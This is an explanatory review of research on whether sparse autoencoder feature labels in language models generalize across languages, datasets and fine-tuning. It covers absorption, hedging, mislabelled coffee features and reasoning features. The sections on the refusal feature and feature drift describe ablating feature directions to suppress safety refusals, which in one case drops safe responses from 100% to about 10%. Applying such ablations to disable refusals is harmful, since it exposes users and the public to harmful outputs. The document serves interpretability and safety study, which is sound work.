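The names of SAE features should change less with the dataset than the names of BERT's neurons, because training selects directions that are active on only a few inputs. But the text used to train the SAE still affects which features exist, and the text used for labelling affects what people call them.

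Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's labels for features in Google's Gemma 3 27B by changing the language of sentences but not their meaning. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two Serbian versions of a sentence differ only in script. Karne kept features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the Serbian versions.

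In layer 53 of 62, the features failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. The gap between English and Serbian was much smaller in layer 16, where the features missed 14.8% of English paraphrases and about 21% of sentences in either Serbian script. Karne acknowledges that selecting features that already fired on the English and Russian sentences exaggerates the gap with Serbian. That bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, and the only obvious explanation for the difference between them is that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic.

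Labels from two different language models gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the features themselves responded unevenly. A labeller who had seen Serbian examples could have written a more cautious label, but the feature would still have missed the same sentences. The model may still represent the missed meaning, since Karne notes that a more general feature might fire instead.

Some labels are wrong even in English. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. When a model wrote new text to match each label, the text didn't activate the feature at all. One label described web development instructions, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. The other described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show off a rival labelling method, so they don't indicate how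 common such errors are.

Other features carry over well to new data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet some features also responded to images of the same concept, an observation they call very preliminary. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label, written from one dataset, concerned hallucination (claims the model makes up). The label also fits the feature's top examples in the SAE's own training text. When GPT-5 used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 new cases, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations. Those cases came from the dataset used to write the label, however, so the result is little evidence that the label fits other kinds of text.

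### The refusal feature that web text did not produce

Better labelling can't help if the SAE never learned a feature for the concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model. They trained one on the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

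The researchers compared the features with a *refusal direction*, which earlier work had used to suppress or induce refusals. It is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then approximated $r$ using features from each SAE. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. Of the three chat SAE features that contributed most, two fired at the end of harmful requests and the third at the end of harmless ones. Of the top three in the Pile SAE, one fired mostly at the end of the assistant's replies and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

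The single Pile feature closest to $r$ fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers read it as "referring to harm". Someone searching that dictionary for refusal might well have settled on it. To compare it with the closest chat feature, the researchers took each feature's decoder direction $d$, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every token and layer:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

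This removes everything along the direction, including contributions from other features. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature's direction got around refusals more often than removing the Pile feature's, and slightly more often than removing $r$ itself.

The usual quality measures showed little sign of this. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE 75%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly finds that SAEs can reconstruct activations accurately long before their features become reproducible.

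Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that adding a feature for them would do little to improve an SAE of this size. A wider SAE might have learned one. Their results also suggest that the training text was the main cause, because an SAE trained on chat text and the base model (the model before chat training) approximated $r$ better than one trained on the Pile and the chat model.

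The study is limited to one small model and one SAE per dataset, and the random seed alone can change which features an SAE learns. The researchers chose the Pile feature for its similarity to $r$, and another Pile feature might have worked better. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several distinct directions that control refusal about equally well, so an SAE could miss $r$ and still contain a feature useful for controlling refusal.

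### Training on the model's own text

If unsuitable training text gives an SAE the wrong features, one remedy is to train it on text that the model generated. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only the start-of-text marker and collected what it generated, roughly 100 million tokens for most models. They trained SAEs on this text and compared them with SAEs trained on other datasets.

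They first measured stability by training each SAE twice with different seeds and pairing the features of the two dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of the decoder directions was at least 0.7. For the base model Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on its own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on one of three sets of instructions and answers. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, SAEs trained on two of the three instruction sets were almost exactly as stable as those trained on the model's own text. SAEs trained on ordinary web text from the Pile were more stable than those trained on self-generated text in all five models where they compared the two.

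Other results favour training SAEs on self-generated text. Cho and colleagues call a feature "fake" if it fires on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on self-generated text had a smaller share of fake features in five of seven models, although the shares were under 1% whatever the training text. Simple classifiers that used the SAEs' output were more accurate with self-generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons, often by less than a percentage point.

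This is decent evidence that the training text matters, but weak evidence that a model's own text is the best choice. The researchers didn't examine what individual features meant, so the study doesn't show whether the features' names would have been more accurate.

### Features chosen on one dataset and tested on another

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a feature chosen for a concept in one dataset still tracks it in others. The concept was *answerability*, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2. They searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and selected them by accuracy rather than by label. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that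 uses the whole activation vector.

On SQuAD, the best features reached about 0.8 accuracy and the probe about 0.9. The researchers then tested both on other kinds of question, such as equations with a missing value and questions about people who may or may not be famous. Several features did well on the equations, and a few did well on the questions about people, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the poor results came from the kind of question.

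The SAE did contain features that worked on the harder datasets. The researchers searched each dataset separately and found a feature with an accuracy above 0.8 every time, but it was often a different one. Someone could reasonably have named the best feature on SQuAD "answerability" and then relied on it for yes/no questions, where another feature was better. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good features are available.

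The linear probe's uneven results show that the problem isn't limited to SAEs. But probes did clearly better than SAEs when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training examples, and combinations of about 20 fit them but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

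### Using a base model's features on a chat model

Developers usmake a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, and training a new SAE each time takes a lot of compute. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), an earlier post by Kissane and colleagues, tested whether an SAE trained on the base model also works on the chat model. They replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it predicted text nearly as well as with an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning, and for a small number of tokens with very large activations.

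Labels may not carry over even when reconstruction is good. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, also found that base SAEs reconstructed chat models fairly well, with 7–9% more of the variance left unexplained. They then gave the base and chat versions of each model identical text and looked at tokens where the two versions' activations clearly differed. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both.

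For Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose activity harmful instructions raised most in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. The features that controlled refusal already existed in the base SAE, but they fired in different contexts after fine-tuning. A label based on a feature's activity in the base model could easily leave out its role in refusal, although the study didn't test any labels.

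Current practice partly accounts for this. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the base model's SAEs on the chat model's own replies to public collections of prompts. They write that this keeps the features interpretable. The 2024 post on transfer had not evaluated how interpretable its own fine-tuned SAE was, and a feature can remain interpretable while its old label becomes wrong. It is safer to write new labels based on the chat model's activity.

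### What broader labelling and intervention can fix

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221. Karne similarly suggests drawing labelling examples from several languages. Broader labelling would help most if people looked at the top examples from each dataset separately, because a pooled list can come entirely from the dataset with the highest activations. Broader labelling can also make a disappointing feature less misleading, since an engineer who reads the label "referring to harm" has some warning that the feature may not control refusal.

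Intervening on a feature to confirm its effect removes the risk of relying on a wrong label, but it shows little about when the feature fires. A "deception" feature could make a model lie when turned up and still stay inactive during many ordinary lies. Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector would need to measure how often it misses deception in the languages and kinds of conversation where the model will be used.

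## First-letter features that miss some of their own words

A word's first letter, like Arabic script, can be checked mechanically, so researchers can measure how often a feature misses it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAE features on first letters and found that features with seemingly accurate names fail to activate on some words that fit those names. On those words, a more specific feature supplies the first-letter information. The researchers call this *feature absorption*.

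### How to find the feature for a letter

A language model receives each token as a single vector rather than as a string of letters, so it has to learn in training that "dog" starts with D. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word without its answer. The model does this task well, so its activations must contain information about the word's first letter.

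To find the feature for each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe for that letter on the residual stream at the new word. They then took the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction. They checked this method with *k-sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on all the SAE's features, keeps the *k* features with the largest weights, and trains a second classifier on only those. With *k* = 1, this gave nearly the same results.

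They did this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and scored each letter's feature by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. No SAE matched the probes. When an SAE had few active features per token, its letter features rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. With many active features, they missed fewer but fired on wrong words more often. No setting was best for every letter, since rare letters such as Z did best in the SAEs with the fewest active features.

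### The S feature and the word "short"

In one SAE on layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most of these words, but not on "short". Another feature, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Feature 1085 also carries some of the S direction. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 fires on other S words, so the two features push the residual stream about equally far towards S.

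To find out what the model relied on for "short", Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the 25 wrong ones. Ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by even 0.5. After they removed the part of 1085's decoder direction that lay along the S probe, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the feature's S component.

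This second ablation makes the case stronger than most evidence of missed concepts. When Karne found features that missed Serbian sentences, the model might have represented those sentences differently. Here the model represents "short" as starting with S in the same direction it uses for other S words, so the exception arises only in the SAE.

### How common splitting and absorption are

Absorption is a troublesome form of *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding features to the k-sparse probe one at a time. If another feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the concept. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each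 later one by less than 0.01.

They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem because both features are easy to find. That is fair for someone who looks for every match, but anyone who stops at the first feature labeled "starts with L" will miss either the capitalized or the lowercase words.

To measure absorption, they first find the feature or features that a letter has split into. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent, and estimate every feature's ablation effect on them. A word counts as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

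$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and the measure probably undercounts. It ignores words whose first letter is represented by several features together, and words on which the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablations at the word have little effect. The researchers suggest instead measuring how much of the probe's direction a feature supplies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this, requiring one feature to supply at least 40%, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

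Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and varied widely between letters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). At that rate, "starts with S" poorly describes when the feature fires.

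Absorption also affects concepts other than letters. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features.

### Why training for sparsity rewards absorption

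Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss when one concept always accompanies another. Let $p$ be the direction for the parent concept, "starts with S", and $c$ the direction for the child concept, "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation is $x = p$ on most S words, $x = p + c$ on "short", and zero elsewhere. The SAE has two features, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the second absorbs from the first:

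$$w_1^{\text{enc}} = p - \delta c, \quad d_1 = p, \qquad w_2^{\text{enc}} = c, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

On an ordinary S word, the first feature has an activation of 1 and the second 0, so the reconstruction is $p$. On "short", the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is exactly right for every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction term of the loss doesn't favour either solution, but the sparsity term does. Suppose, as in the researchers' toy experiment, that 20% of tokens are ordinary S words and an unrealistic 5% are "short".

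| Token | Share of tokens | Activations without absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Activations with full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S word other than "short" | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Any other word | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average total per token | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In general, the average is $0.20 + 0.05\,(2 - \delta)$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Absorption therefore reduces the sparsity penalty by a sixth without making reconstruction worse.

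The proof omits the decoder's length, which the loss in *Scaling Monosemanticity* multiplies by each activation. Absorption makes $d_2$ longer, up to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Including that factor raises the penalty for "short" under full absorption from 1 to 1.41, which is still less than the penalty of 2 without absorption. In SAEs that fix the number of active features instead of penalising activity, absorption allows another feature to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

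The proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't establish that training will find the absorbing one. In the toy experiments, an SAE with four features recovered four independent concepts perfectly, but it learned the absorbing solution when one concept occurred only alongside another.

The problem also occurs when the concepts aren't perfectly nested. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time, the parent's feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Many concepts that people care about are only loosely nested, so their features may often fire too weakly rather than not firing at all. A detector with a high threshold would miss those cases too.

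### Ablating a feature that is already silent

An engineer who ablated feature 6510, the S feature, to stop the model from using the letter S would see the ablation work on most S words. But the feature's activation is zero on "short", so the model would still answer S for that word.

The engineer would not see this from the feature's label or from its top-activating examples, all words that start with S. Even a test on random text might not contain "short". The engineer would need a list of S words or a probe to find the exceptions, and would then have to suppress several features together.

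Another option is to remove everything along the S feature's decoder direction, as Kissane and colleagues did with refusal. In the two-feature example, this turns $p + c$ into $c$, which removes the letter no matter which feature supplied it. It would work less cleanly on the real model because feature 6510's decoder direction only partly matches the S probe (cosine similarity of about 0.6).

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and a random letter's feature to its usual value. This often worked with the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9. But the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, and the edits worked better with narrower SAEs. Absorption would produce this pattern, although they don't report whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

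### What larger dictionaries add and what they combine

If absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, using smaller ones would reduce it, but they would also miss some of the information that larger ones capture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". Inserting such features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked.

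Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though it has no feature for "blue".

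To see whether features break down into simpler parts, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* rewrote each direction as a sum of about four components from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the capital-E component if the Einstein feature had absorbed part of a first-letter feature. Steering with a feature labelled "Albert Einstein" may therefore also steer the model towards German things and words that start with E.

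The evidence for these breakdowns is decent but incomplete. Given only the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random features, which makes the test fairly easy. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the breakdowns don't show that the language model uses the components as units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several for each task.

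### Many features for one continuous concept

Splitting can also happen when a concept has no natural parts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. Two coordinates are enough to describe every point, but the SAEs lowered their loss by giving each feature its own arc. Adding features made the arcs shorter, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of them.

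Similar shapes occur in language models. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2's activations for the days of the week, reconstructed from a cluster of SAE features, formed a cycle. If an SAE divides such a cycle among several features, each feature can have an accurate label, but ablating one affects only its part of the cycle.

Tiling may also leave fewer features for everything else. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most common concept was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. In the worst case, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because most of the features went to the continuous one. This happens when the benefit of each extra tile shrinks more slowly than the frequency of the next undiscovered concept. The researchers don't know whether it happens in real SAEs. When their simulated points also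 varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra features ran out early, so the problem may not arise in practice.

### Dictionaries that keep the general feature

Bussmann and colleagues designed *Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. Training adds up the reconstruction error for several nested parts of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

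Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. Suppose the S feature is in the smallest part and the "short" feature comes later. If the S feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest part reconstructs neither $p$ nor $c$, and its squared error on that word is 2 instead of 1. Training now penalizes this extra error, which encourages general features to keep firing.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and about 40 active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. That seems a good trade for anyone who wants to choose features by name.

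Bussmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the labels of 1,000 features. The Matryoshka features scored about the same as the standard ones, so the usual label score barely reflected a tenfold difference in absorption.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small set of subfeatures, which can be active only when the general feature is. For example, a subfeature for corgis can't be active unless the feature for dogs is. This SAE needed little extra computation and reconstructed activations better than a standard one. It also had less absorption, and absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. The rule doesn't remove absorption entirely, because one general feature can still be active in place of another. Muchane and colleagues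 also report that some features remain hard to interpret.

Such hierarchies are hard to recognise from firing patterns alone. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined the common rule that one feature is the child of another if it fires only when the other does. Under this rule, a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as a child of a feature for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature happened to be weakly active on political words. Their own SAE is also trained to align the parent's decoder direction with the child's concept. It matched or beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting at many dictionary sizes.

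### Feature hedging, the opposite error

Fixing absorption can introduce another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes related concepts together, which the paper calls *feature hedging*. This happens because mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has only one feature for both "starts with S" and "short", at the frequencies used above. If the feature's direction is exactly $p$, the SAE reconstructs ordinary S words perfectly but misses $c$ on the 5% of tokens that are "short", for an average squared error of 0.050. The best single direction is about $p + 0.24\,c$, scaled to length 1, which has an error of 0.038. In the paper's experiment, a one-feature SAE trained at these frequencies mixed in $c$ at about a quarter of the strength of $p$.

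A hedged feature can have an accurate label and still push the output towards something the label doesn't mention. Hedging requires only a correlation between concepts, not a strict hierarchy, and it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss rather than the sparsity term. It is worst in small dictionaries, unlike absorption, which is worst in large ones. Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features and found less hedging as size increased, but every SAE had some.

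Matryoshka SAEs are vulnerable to hedging because their inner parts act as small dictionaries. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent feature's encoder, while hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner parts less weight in the loss. Weighting each part at about 0.75 times the next larger one gave better results on several benchmarks than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. But they show that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

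Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a case in which the specific features disappear into the general one, which they also call absorption. Suppose $k$ members of a family such as fruit are active at once, each consisting of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ in total, while a single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is cheaper when

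$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This threshold held closely in simulations. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the arrangement of the decoder directions followed the predicted order, including for families the researchers had set aside for testing. However, they had switched to this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended heavily on family size. When they steered the model on layer 6, adding a family's shared direction made the model more likely to name the general category, but adding the direction for a single member had the same median effect.

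## Coffee and reasoning features that respond to the wrong things

Absorption makes a feature miss words that fit its name, but a feature can also fire on text that its name doesn't cover. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found several such features when they tried to reproduce the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on a public model.

### A coffee feature that worked

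The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well on small versions of Anthropic's tests. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter" or "crema", and it fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee.

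Steering results also matched the feature's name. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos. When the researchers added the feature's direction at strength 2, it wrote about coffee. When they subtracted the direction on a prompt about a part of Swedish breakfasts grown mainly in Brazil, the answer changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Features for regret, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their names suggested.

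### Coffins, morsels and cups of poison

Other features fired on text that their labels gave no hint of:

| Label | Where else the feature fired | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | "coffin" | Turned down, it replaced "coffin" with "casket" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "morsel" and "morals" | Turned up, it produced "Morocco" after one prompt and "morning" after another |
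| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Exposure in photography | Turned down, it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | "cup of poison", but not "coffee" on its own | Turned up, it produced water at one strength and wine and beer at another |

The coffee and Morocco features seem to respond to the letters "coff" and "mor" rather than to a drink or a country. The layer 29 feature didn't fire on a passage about a barista, even though it contained the word "coffee". Llama treats "coffee" as one token, so "coff" never appeared separately.

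*Polysemantic residue*, the weaker and unrelated activations that don't appear among a feature's top examples, partly explains unexpected firing. Bricken and colleagues had warned that some polysemanticity might be hidden in low activations. Suppose a feature's threshold for firing is 1, and its encoder's dot product with the activation vector is 7 on passages about coffee and 1.5 on passages about coffins. Subtracting the threshold gives activations of 6 and 0.5. A labeller who sees only the top 20 passages will then see only passages about coffee, even if the feature fires more often on coffins.

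Residue doesn't explain every case. The exposure feature fired strongly on photography, so its label was too narrow even for high activations. A layer 15 feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, nearly all of which must have been unrelated to the climate. Ronge and colleagues list five other features active on more than 90% of tokens. No short name based on top examples could describe the activity of such a feature.

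### Similar names and different behaviour

Searching these dictionaries for "coffee" returns more than 150 features, five of them in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguish those five, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". The feature with the matching label was the most active of the five for only two of the lists. The test is rough, since many terms were invented phrases such as "Espresso diplomacy", and a feature that needs a phrase like "cup of" before it had little chance of being the most active. Still, the result gives someone choosing among the five little reason to trust the differences in wording.

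Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have exactly the same label, "references to coffee". Steering with them gave different results on the prompt about a favourite drink:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cocktails, with coffee in passing | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | Broken text, mostly the word "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Cocktails |
| 10 | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
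| 30 | Broken text | Repeated words such as "shop", "beans" and "table" | Fluent text about coffee |

At strength 30, the layer 19 feature acted much like the invented coffee feature, pushing the model towards words that follow "coffee". The layer 29 feature, which fires on "coffin", is more worrying because it produced fluent text about coffee at a strength where the other two produced nonsense. This is probably because its direction promotes words beginning with "coff", and "coffee" is the obvious one after "My favorite drink is". Someone who checked the label only by turning the feature up on that prompt would have confirmed it. The funeral prompt, on which the model avoided the word "coffin", shows why steering tests need contexts where the suspected meanings would lead to different words.

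Steering with other features also had odd effects. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at steering strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model mention coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strength 6. A feature labelled with pigeons made it name the American robin at every strength reported. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while it tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and have little effect in late ones. These observations come from single continuations of about 70 tokens, so the soccer answer may be an accident of sampling.

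Ronge and colleagues didn't estimate how common such failures are, so their results don't show how often a label is wrong. Their dictionaries were also far smaller than Anthropic's largest. They assume that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method for safety, which is a reasonable standard. They recommend putting less effort into what a feature represents and more into predicting what happens when someone changes it.

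### How researchers select reasoning features

Coffee has an obvious vocabulary, so a person can easily check a coffee feature against unrelated words. A reasoning feature is harder to check because reasoning has no fixed vocabulary, though words and phrases such as "wait", "first" and "let me" often accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features selected for reasoning respond to more than such phrases. In earlier studies, steering with features of this type had made models reason at greater length, which seemed to support calling them reasoning features.

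Researchers usually find these features by *contrastive selection*: they run text with and without reasoning through a model and keep the features whose activity differs most. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each cut to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

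$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

They kept the top 100 features as candidates in each of 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer, the source of the reasoning texts and, in two cases, the ranking measure. The models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama families. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text. But reasoning texts also differ from web pages in their wording, and contrastive selection doesn't show which difference a feature responds to.

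### Adding a few words to ordinary text

To find out, the researchers looked up the words and short phrases on which each candidate feature fired most strongly and inserted a few into web text, typically three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting them at the start or replacing random words, and used whichever raised the feature's activation most.

In the main configurations, this raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8. Taking the best of eight attempts inflates these numbers somewhat, but with 500 texts on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of even 0.2. The two older Gemma 2 models responded much less, with large effects for at most 8% of candidates.

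In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so much of the match in averages comes from a few very large activations.

This test is fair for reasoning features because adding three words to a web page doesn't turn its text into reasoning. It would be unfair for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which *should* activate when the bridge's name is inserted. The test also doesn't rule out that a feature responds both to "let me think" and to real deduction.

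### Searching for counterexamples

The remaining candidates didn't respond to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini read a feature's top examples and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote text that fit this pattern without containing any reasoning, and paraphrased the top examples. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half its highest activation on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three of each, or after ten rounds.

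Feature 1123 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, fired on the model's first-person calculation of how many stickers Jane has left if she starts with 7 and gives 4 away. It didn't fire on an impersonal paraphrase of the same subtraction, but it did fire on a passage whose narrator "first comprehensively" filters a colony's water supply and "next" inspects the tanks. Gemini concluded that the feature detects first-person accounts of a procedure that contain adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". Another feature fired on text that split a multiplication into steps, and also on text about wrapping plates "separately" to pack them.

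The researchers tested 248 features this way in the main configurations, and Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. It also rejected all 117 tested in three further models. But the test is hard to pass. Gemini proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict, and a determined search might find exceptions to almost any name. Running the procedure on features with well-supported names, such as feature 9463 for coffee, would show whether any of them pass.

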